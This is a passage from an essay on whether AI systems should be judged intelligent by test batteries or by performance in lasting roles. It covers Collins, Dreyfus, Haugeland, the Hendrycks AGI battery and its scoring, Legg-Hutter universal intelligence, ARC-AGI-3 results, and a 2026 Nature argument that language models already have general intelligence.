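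Supporters of the role argument can reply that Collins passed only after years among gravitational-wave physicists. The best of the astronomers had heard talks by these physicists, read papers for committees and followed the popular science magazines, and the group still scored only 19 points. Ordinary reading and occasional seminars don't seem to produce the fluency. The test can't show whether Collins became fluent by talking to physicists or just by paying attention to the field for ten years, because no contestant had spent ten years reading everything about gravitational waves without speaking to anyone. A language model is roughly that contestant, and a high score for one would show that talking to physicists is unnecessary, at least for these questions.

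Collins got his understanding through long immersion, but a short test could still detect it, just as a short test can show that someone has learned arithmetic.

Supporters of tests should worry instead that seven specialists could not tell Collins from someone who could do the work. Had they been hiring, they might well have chosen him for a job he could not do. This supports the evidential claim, since good answers to questions about a job turned out to be weak evidence of being able to do it. But the remedy in this case is another test. A sheet of calculations would have exposed him in ten minutes, which is presumably why the organisers left it out. The decomposition reply therefore survives, because the examiners had tested only some of the tasks in a physicist's role.

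When a promising signal arrived in September 2015, Collins kept 104 emails from the first two days. They were written by 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He could look up the physics, but he no longer knew how seriously to take each writer, a loss that a sheet of calculations would not reveal. He thinks it takes years to learn this.

### Knowledge that belongs to groups

Collins thinks his work on expertise has large consequences for machines. His book *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) disputes that the success of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, has brought humanlike computers close. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) places him among the field's outside critics. Over three books, he has complained that the builders of AI haven't noticed that they need machines capable of socialisation, of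 growing into a society as a child does. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that human intelligence is a property of societies, not of individuals, which is the view behind his complaint. A person's fluency depends on the groups she has lived in, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it. This is about the best theoretical support for the constitutive claim.

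Collins revised his argument in response to language models. He used to object that programmers were trying to write a society's rules into a machine from outside. Models learn from what people have written, and he grants that this comes nearer to socialisation than anything before it. His objection now is that models get their socialisation in the wrong order and from the wrong place. A child starts in a family, a small and trusting group in which things keep their names from one day to the next, and Collins speculates that this gives her her idea of truth. A model starts somewhere in the middle of school, with the entire internet to read. He thinks that even a conscious newborn who could miraculously read would form no stable picture of the world if she had only the internet for company.

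Collins's idea that a machine must be socialised from the start, like a newborn, is a guess, and his own later work gives some reason to doubt it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, a subject on which there are many falsehoods online. Every model said no. Collins and Thorne attributed this to the weight of written opinion or to corrections that developers made by hand. Collins had earlier described such corrections as a late form of socialisation, with the programmers as surrogate parents. If late socialisation can produce a steady answer on vaccines, the order of the stages may matter less than he thought. He could fairly reply that correcting a model on one famous subject doesn't amount to a full upbringing.

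Collins and Thorne argue more generally that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down solutions. Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door and reveals a goat. The contestant should now switch, because her first door still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves two in three for the remaining door. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the glass doors online in the meantime, or that someone had inserted the answer.

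So Collins and Thorne wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse, and gave it to 20 models in April 2025. All 20 said the contestant should switch doors to improve her chance of winning the car. The ten people whose answers they used all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite even. Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle to the people, which would encourage anyone to look for differences in the new one. They also excluded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they said only yes or no. A model's answer that covers only the odds at least rests on the reasonable assumption that a person playing for a car wants the car.

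Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the goat problem within a year or two, because people will have discussed the paper by then. Someone who thinks that models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to test each new model on a twist that nobody has written about. Collins once tried something close to that. He kept the doors opaque and had the goats defecate on their way in, which would presumably leave a trail. On his and Thorne's account, ChatGPT should have failed, but it handled this perfectly, and they admit that how it did so is a puzzle.

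They conclude that "the intelligence is in the humans". *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) goes further and calls it a category error to compare AI with individual people at all, because human intelligence comes from cooperation and shared language across generations. But a laboratory can pick the abler of two applicants even though neither of them invented calculus. If relying on other people's ideas disqualified a machine, it would disqualify both applicants too. Collins and Thorne see this problem, but say they are not engaging with the possibility that growing understanding in people is the same sort of thing.

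They could answer that people also contribute to the knowledge they draw on. Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise is parasitic, because a field's language would decay if nobody did the work it describes. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly classes the models with print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to reorganise what others have made. On that view, a model is more like a very good library than a colleague. This may be right about many models, but parasitism alone can't establish it, because Collins was obviously intelligent even though he added nothing to the detectors and relied entirely on the physicists' talk.

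### Dreyfus and the unwritten background

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the rule-writers well before Collins did. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people understand things against a background of shared practices that nobody could list. To know what a chair is, someone has to know how bodies bend and get tired, and how chairs go with tables, meals and lectures. A programmer could write rules for all this, but each rule would need further rules about when it applied, and so on without end. People don't need these rules because they grew up using chairs.

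Language models weaken this argument without refuting it. Nobody listed the background for them, but they picked up a good deal of it from text written by people who take things like chairs for granted. Dreyfus may well have been right that a list was impossible, and researchers made their great advances with language after they stopped trying to write one.

Dreyfus also argued that a computer would need a body. Collins had disagreed with him about this long before language models existed. Collins's example was a talking lion cub that grew up among people. He thought it would learn what chairs are from seeing people sit down, although its own legs are the wrong shape for chairs. He argued that a society needs members with bodies to have a language about chairs, but that one member can learn the language without the usual body. The only real case in the discussion is Madeleine, a patient of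 the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth and spoke fluently. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks wrote about her for other purposes and isn't a reliable source on this. Dreyfus and his ally Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back. A language model has neither, so if it understands chairs, the body matters even less than Collins wanted to claim.

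Dreyfus's best answer is that writing leaves out what everybody in a practice takes for granted. Collins and Thorne describe scientists who tried to build an early kind of laser from circuit diagrams. They naturally put a heavy capacitor, about as big as a car battery, on the bench. The laser didn't work, and studying the diagrams longer wouldn't have helped. People who had spent time with a successful group hung the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, where its lead was short, and their lasers could work. The length of the lead mattered because of its inductance, but many builders didn't know this and just copied their friends.

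Later somebody understood the inductance and wrote it down, so any reader could learn it. Collins and Thorne expect that new unwritten know-how will always arise as fast as people record the old. If so, a system that only reads will permanently be somewhat behind the people at the bench. That is a real handicap, but a clever physicist in a distant country with nobody to visit has it too. She might also discover the short lead by experimenting, which requires a laboratory but not social contact.

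Dreyfus's mistake about chess is a warning for both sides. He argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole and don't search through endless sequences of moves, and he wrongly predicted that no computer would beat one. The machines won by searching a little further than anyone had expected to be enough, which shows that how people do something is poor evidence that it can't be done another way. Collins accepts that Dreyfus was wrong about chess, but thinks his claims helped people see that the winning machines did not work like a human being.

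### Haugeland and having something at stake

John Haugeland, a philosopher who studied under Dreyfus, thought the missing ingredient was caring. He wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". A reader understands a story about a man who betrays his friend partly because she cares what sort of person she is and could be ashamed herself. Haugeland applied this idea to science in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998). A scientist who understands her subject won't leave an impossible result unresolved. She checks the instruments, then the theory, and if such results persist, she may have to give up a way of working that she has built her life on.

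Language models have learned from millions of people who did give a damn, so they can write apologies, expressions of embarrassment and careful corrections, but little happens to them if they are wrong. When Collins asked an early ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One seems not to exist, and two had titles adapted from other people's books. A scholar who did that in a job application would dread being found out. Collins thought the model made these mistakes because it did not know what truth is. He thinks human intelligence depends on moral integrity, because people can't build knowledge together unless they mostly tell each other the truth.

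But dread is only one way to make somebody careful. Collins himself remarks that developers could stop the false book titles by having a program check them against a list. The caring of Haugeland's scientist protects the science by making her stop at an impossible result, recheck the instruments and then question the theory. A system that does the same protects the science too. It may lack the dread that keeps her awake at night, but that seems to belong to her welfare and character more than to her intelligence. Haugeland would say that the checking won't last without the dread, because only someone with something to lose keeps checking when the work is tedious and the answer is unwelcome. One could test that prediction by watching a system for long enough.

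The argument over LIGO's noise suggests that understanding a field doesn't require the stakes that come with a role in it. For Barish, machines costing about a hundred million dollars depended on the answer. Collins stood to lose only an argument, and he still asked the right question. Haugeland could reply that Collins cared about getting the physics right, and after so many years among physicists he surely did. But in that case understanding requires caring about something, which people can do without any position in society. The castaway trying to collect rainwater before she dies of thirst has more at stake than Barish did. And giving a machine a minister's office or a shop would not by itself give it anything to lose.

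## A test battery meant to cover all of human cognition

The physicists who judged Collins gave him no calculations to do, so they missed the most obvious difference between him and their colleagues. One way to avoid such gaps is to test everything a human mind can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Their tests cover ten abilities and together give a score from 0 to 100 per cent. A system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI by their definition, even if it has only ever taken tests.

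The thirty-three authors include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics, so the definition has the support of people who disagree about deep learning. They leave out bodily skills and don't claim that the score predicts which jobs a system could take over. Other researchers study that question with tests based on paid work.

### Where the ten abilities come from

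Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of giving people many different mental tests and looking at which scores go together. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for example, usually do well on another and, somewhat less reliably, on a timed test of spotting matching symbols. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds a small number of underlying abilities that would account for such patterns.

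The theory arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as remembering paired words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the top layer is a single general factor, g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts over 80 narrow abilities and 16 broad ones in a standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the broad abilities, including smell and touch, as physical or sensory, and adapted the others into ten abilities for machines. Each of the ten contributes up to 10 points to the total.

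| Ability | An example of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
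| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

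GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 came from mathematics, reasoning, and handling images and sound. Both models scored zero on storing new memories and on avoiding invented facts.

The web page for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores for only these two models, both old by late 2026 standards. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, would do better with the right software around it, especially on memory, but would still fall short of 100. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps and think only long-term memory needs a breakthrough. Khoja, one of the battery's authors, gave a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028.

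Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with taking the list of abilities from an established theory, which keeps them from adjusting it to suit a result. But it points out that the theory doesn't determine how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each ability should count, or how to combine the scores. Planning counts for only 1 per cent of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and working out what other people believe counts for 2 per cent.

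### Full marks on everything except memory

Suppose a later system gets full marks on nine of the abilities and nothing on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean of its scores is

(9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the result:

(100^9 × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they give this example as a warning. They say such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia" and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

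Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for the total lack of another. He instead uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent. The forgetful system scores 90 when the exponent is 1, 81 when it is 0.5, 35 when it is 0.1, and 0 when it is 0, where the mean becomes the geometric mean. Fourati then averages the scores over exponents from -1 to 1. By that measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, down from 58 per cent in an earlier version of the battery.

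He thinks 24 per cent is more realistic, partly because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on a hard reasoning benchmark. But there is no reason to expect two tests of different difficulty to produce the same percentage. His figures also depend on how he treats zero scores. GPT-5's exact geometric mean is 0, but he reports 16 per cent because his calculation replaces the zero score with a tiny positive number. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the zero with a millionth gives the forgetful system a geometric mean of 25 per cent, while replacing it with a billionth gives 13 per cent.

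A shopkeeper has to remember her commitments, such as a promise on Monday to keep a coat for a customer until Friday. A system with no lasting memory would sell the coat on Tuesday, however good it was at calculus, so 0 describes its ability to do this work better than 90 does. For translating a contract in one sitting, 90 is if anything too low.

Neither mean works as a general measure, though. Suppose there are two candidates for minister, one deaf from birth and the other unable to form new memories, who each get full marks on everything else (ignoring the few other tests that use sound). Both score 90 by the arithmetic mean and 0 by the geometric mean. But deaf people can run ministries, while someone who forgets every meeting by the next morning can't without extraordinary help. To tell the candidates apart, an examiner has to know which score is zero and what ministers do. This supports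 the role argument, but only modestly, because an examiner can know what a role requires without putting the system in it.

A forgetful system could also keep notes, as the shopkeeper does when she pins a label to the coat. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds. When developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding a model an enormous amount of text at once, they call it a "capability contortion" and say it fails for work that depends on context built up over days or weeks. They may be right about that practice, but the customer only cares whether the coat is there on Friday. The more serious problem with notes is that somebody has to recognise a casual remark on Monday as a promise and write it down.

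Remembering a promise is also different from keeping it. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues that examiners can find out whether a system "preserves commitments" only by testing it repeatedly over a long interaction. The battery includes a similar test of whether a system keeps applying a person's rules and corrections over time without a reminder. If the shopkeeper remembers her promise but sells the coat anyway because someone offered her double, she lacks honesty, which an intelligence test can reasonably leave out.

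### Why a few tests are enough for people

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few hours of testing because people's scores on different tests correlate. Somebody who does better than most at reasoning usually does better than most at vocabulary and memory too, so a psychologist can draw conclusions about tests she didn't give. The general factor g summarizes these correlations.

The arithmetic is simple if every pair of tests has the same correlation, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.5, the total of nine tests correlates with a tenth test at

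0.5 × √9 ÷ √(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.5 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.67.

If the correlation is 0, the result is 0, and nine excellent scores don't help predict the tenth. The prediction therefore depends on the correlations, which psychologists measured in people.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because of how they acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the abilities she used to learn it would have let her learn many other things. Engineers can instead give a machine skill through built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. A chess program's skill is therefore strong evidence of its programmers' intelligence but much weaker evidence of its own.

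David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo had raised a similar worry about intelligence tests in "IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet" (2012). They noted that fairly simple programs could already pass some IQ tests, and argued that such tests depend on assumptions about the test taker. These assumptions are so safe for people that nobody needs to state them. For example, a test designer can assume that someone who completes a difficult number series can also recognise their own kitchen.

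In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI progresses along a single line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They call an intelligence strange if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. Such an intelligence may have a superhuman insight and then make a mistake few people would. They say that IQ puzzles correlate at best with one kind of ability "in one species", and that a high score on them shows nothing about a machine's general abilities.

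However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also weakens arguments based on the silly mistakes of language models. If an intelligence is strange, a silly mistake is as poor a guide to its other abilities as a brilliant answer. They compare judging machines by human tasks to a dolphin faulting people for poor echolocation. Filling a role is also a human task, so a machine that failed as a shopkeeper because of one odd weakness might still be highly intelligent in their broad sense, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.

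There is some evidence for a general factor in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two research groups who found that many capabilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computing used to train them, so a model that does better at law is probably also better at chemistry. But a correlation can't reveal an ability that every system lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing memories, so that score did not vary and could not correlate with the others, which improved. A person who got full marks in mathematics but could form no new memories would have a rare neurological condition, whereas this profile was normal for language models.

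The same test can also measure different things in different takers. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an old intelligence test, the taker chooses the piece that completes a visual pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. The models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when given the same puzzles as text. The picture version therefore seems to have measured mainly how well those models could make out the patterns, while it measures reasoning in people with normal eyesight, who see the patterns easily.

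Training can also damage construct validity. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that once developers aim at a benchmark, it may come to measure familiarity with its format. Hendrycks and colleagues have a fairly good defence against this. They specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can always write new ones, and they advise rewording questions to catch models that have learned the answers. But rewording would not have shown that a picture puzzle was testing a machine's vision, because somebody had to think of that possibility and present the puzzle in another form.

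### The arithmetic of a large sample

A defender of batteries could give up on g and rely on random sampling, which requires no theory of the mind. Suppose examiners draw 1,000 tasks at random from a very long list, and the system succeeds at 900. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.0095, and the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.9 percentage points. The examiners can be fairly confident that the system would succeed at between 88 and 92 per cent of the whole list.

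Test results can show only how well a system does on the kinds of tasks that somebody could put on a list. Suppose those tasks make up 70 per cent of what people do with their intelligence, and the system can do 90 per cent of them. Its overall share is then 63 per cent if it can do none of the other 30 per cent, and 93 per cent if it can do all of it. Testing a million listed tasks would cut the margin of error on the 90 per cent figure to 0.06 of a percentage point, but would not narrow that thirty-point range.

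The 70 per cent is made up, and it is hard to see how anyone could replace it with a real figure. The minister who turned from waiting lists to housing could be said to have done one thing in those years or ten thousand. An open-ended life also has no fixed list of tasks to sample from, because the person living it keeps adding new ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim to have drawn a random sample, since they use the theory to choose what to cover. But the theory has a similar limit, because factor analysis can find only abilities that affect scores on existing tests. If psychologists have never written a good test of whether people notice that they are working on the wrong problem, the theory doesn't include that as a separate ability, however much people differ in it.

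This hardly matters for people, because someone who scores high on everything else is probably good at noticing such things too. But that guess rests on correlations found in people, so the omission matters more for machines. One test in the battery does require the taker to work out the problem herself. She sorts cards by a rule that the examiner keeps secret, and is told only whether she sorted each card correctly. This test counts for 1 per cent of the total score, and GPT-5 failed it.

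### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence appeared earlier, found a way round the missing list, which was to include everything. In "Universal Intelligence" (2007), they turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any world with rewards that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ(π), is the sum over all such environments, an average of its success that gives simpler environments more weight.

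The weights fall quickly as descriptions get longer. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. One that takes 20 bits has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, so doing well in the first counts 1,024 times as much as in the second.

This is far more general than any battery, but a poor guide to whether a machine is comparable to people. Nobody can calculate a score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Getting a number means testing the agent on a selection of environments, which is another battery. A ministry, with its staff and patients, would take millions of bits to describe, so governing it well for ten years would have a negligible effect on the score. Each environment also specifies its rewards, so the agent never has to work out which aims are worth having.

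Chilson and Schwitzgebel like the idea of many goals in many environments, but they think there is no principled way to weight them all and add them up. Legg and Hutter use simplicity as their principle, which may be a good choice for a general theory of agents. But when people ask whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, they usually care about a small and very complicated part of that range.

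### Learning as the thing to test

Chollet's solution is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, which is how he defines intelligence, instead of measuring the skills themselves. If two players reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, a chess test gives them the same score. On Chollet's measure the first is more intelligent, at least if they started with the same knowledge. A system scores higher if it masters tasks that differ a lot from what it has met before, and lower the more knowledge its builders gave it and the more practice it needed.

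Chollet therefore accepts that a machine can be good at problems set in advance without being good at new ones, which is the premise the role argument was missing. He thinks skill at a task, however great, shows intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. But he responded by designing a test, ARC, rather than concluding that examiners have to put machines into roles. ARC is made of small visual puzzles, each with a new rule, which a person can solve without any special knowledge.

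The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and is closer than most tests to human undertakings as the role argument describes them. It consists of 135 small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, infer the goal, and then reach it. The minister did something a little like this when she discovered that hospital waiting lists depended on housing, but in the game a designer has already settled what counts as winning, and everything the player needs is on the screen.

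According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, human testers solved every environment in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading AI models all scored below 1 per cent. The scoring squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so a system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent, not 10. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, presents results from 458 human participants as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI."

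ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent in the spring. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent.

Scores on other hard tests have also risen, though more slowly. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions in more than 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model scored 8.3 per cent when the exam first appeared and 48.4 per cent by February 2026, against about 90 per cent for human experts. The exam's designers accepted only questions with an unambiguous and easily checked answer, which makes marking fair but excludes questions on which people have lasting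 disagreements.

### The same model with more memory

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the other harness also let Astra keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other, where it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

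OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which is about an earlier model, reports ARC's view that a plain harness makes weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. It contrasts this harness with the ones commercial developers fit to each model. ARC's policy is sensible for comparing companies but less obviously fair for comparing a machine with a person, since human players don't have to forget their reasoning after every move. The score with more memory probably better describes what Astra can do in practical use. Some of the later scores may also come from special harnesses, so they aren't strictly comparable with 62.7.

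Either way, Astra recovered most of the points it lost on the Standard harness when it had better memory. This gives Fourati some support, because a weakness in one ability lowered a score meant to measure others. It also shows that memory within a game falls far short of the memory a role requires. Astra had to remember what it had tried a few moves ago, while the shopkeeper has to remember Monday's promise through four days of other customers.

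### What the falling benchmarks show

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might one day look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* sets this against the reply from ARC Prize's organisers that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. (Some researchers had argued in *Nature* earlier in the year that the evidence was already enough.)

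ARC Prize treated low scores in the spring as evidence that AGI was absent, but in the autumn it didn't treat high scores as proof that AGI had arrived. These positions are consistent if learning new rules is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, just as a lifeguard must be able to swim a length of the pool but also needs other skills. However, if every test is treated as necessary but never sufficient, even in combination with others, no collection of results would count as enough. Hendrycks and colleagues deserve credit for saying in advance what would be enough, even if their list has gaps.

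The speed of the change can encourage supporters of tests. Critics named an ability that machines lacked, designers built a test for it, and machines passed within a year. If that keeps happening, whatever supporters of the role argument think is missing may turn out to be one more ability that can be tested and that machines can acquire. Supporters of the role argument draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Each time machines passed a test, people found that they still couldn't hand over the work they had hoped to, so these supporters conclude that the test must have measured less than its designers intended.

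The other results from the autumn of 2026 give the second group something more definite. ARC Prize listed these systems in October and November:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

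On ARC-AGI-1, Inkling 2 Small was within two points of the leaders. On ARC-AGI-3, which comes from the same organisation and is meant to test much the same general ability, it scored less than 3 per cent. The squared scoring exaggerates the difference, and the systems that did best on ARC-AGI-2 also did best on ARC-AGI-3, so the scores aren't unrelated. But predictions of ARC-AGI-3 scores based on ARC-AGI-1 alone would have been badly wrong for three of these five systems. A score that is such a poor guide to a later test in the same series is a weak basis for predicting how a system will run a shop.

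The best evidence for the supporters of tests would be a record of test scores that predicted how well systems did in lasting positions. So far the evidence is only anecdotal, and it is mixed. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, thought that GPT-6.2, which has the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, was more intelligent than its predecessor but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". He kept doing most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

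## The 2026 claim in Nature that machines have passed

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 appeared, four researchers at the University of California San Diego published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that there was already enough evidence to conclude that the language models of the time had general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiment with Jones). They also argued that intelligence doesn't require having aims of one's own or acting in the physical world, both of which matter a great deal to the role argument.

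### The argument in five steps

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. People infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and they should judge machines in the same way.
3. Across many fields, language models now behave as well as people whom everyone counts as intelligent, and often better.
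4. General intelligence is the best explanation of that behaviour.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

The standard in the first step is lower than it may seem. Chen and colleagues require breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. Erika Johnson, who reported on the essay for their university, writes that they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working, or abilities beyond any person's. Chen told her that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." Comparing machines with individuals avoids the problem Smith-Ruiu raised about Karakalpak, since no individual can do everything either. Chen and colleagues give no exact threshold and admit, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, that any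 would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the third step into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and includes GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. The next includes gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any people reach the third. They don't think any single result is decisive, but that the results add up, as they do when people judge each other.

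But these results can be added together only if they belong to the same system. GPT-4.5 passed for human, while an enhanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as a reader points out in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. Another reader there asks what the "it" with the intelligence is, since only human convention separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 or one conversation from another. Chen and colleagues can reply that the leading models are much alike, and that new ones can usually do what old ones did. That reply is reasonable for mathematics, but it helps less with practical reasoning, the item on the list that the role argument is about, because no comparable competition tests it.

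ARC-AGI-3 soon tested the claim, and the models scored very low that spring. A definition that says "almost all" tasks allows for one failure, but ARC-AGI-3 measured the ability to work out what to do without instructions, which is useful for a great many tasks. Since Astra's results in September, anyone who accepts the argument has better evidence for it than was available when it was published.

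### Stephen Hawking and the Oracle of Delphi

Some critics think that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues argue instead that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence". They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would call a brain in a vat intelligent too. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it.

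Hawking is a convincing example as far as movement goes. But Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, objects that critics care about bodies mainly as a source of feedback, which lets a system try something, see what happens and adapt. He also thinks it is wrong to group Hawking with a brain in a vat. The best answer to the first objection is that feedback can arrive as text. A programmer learns a lot from error messages, and so can a model that runs its own code.

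Supporters of the role argument can accept everything Chen and colleagues say about Hawking. He held a chair at Cambridge for thirty years, supervised students and wrote for a huge audience, doing much of this through a speech synthesizer. His career shows that someone can fill demanding roles through text. If anything, this helps the extension reply, because it suggests that a system without a body could hold a role and be scored in it.

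The other reply is about goals. Chen and colleagues concede that the language models of early 2026 "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They say this doesn't matter, because "intelligence does not require autonomy". They think an idealised Oracle of Delphi that answered questions accurately and otherwise did nothing would count as intelligent, even though, unlike the real priestess, it would have no religious office or duties. They add that people having both intelligence and autonomy doesn't show that intelligence requires autonomy, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

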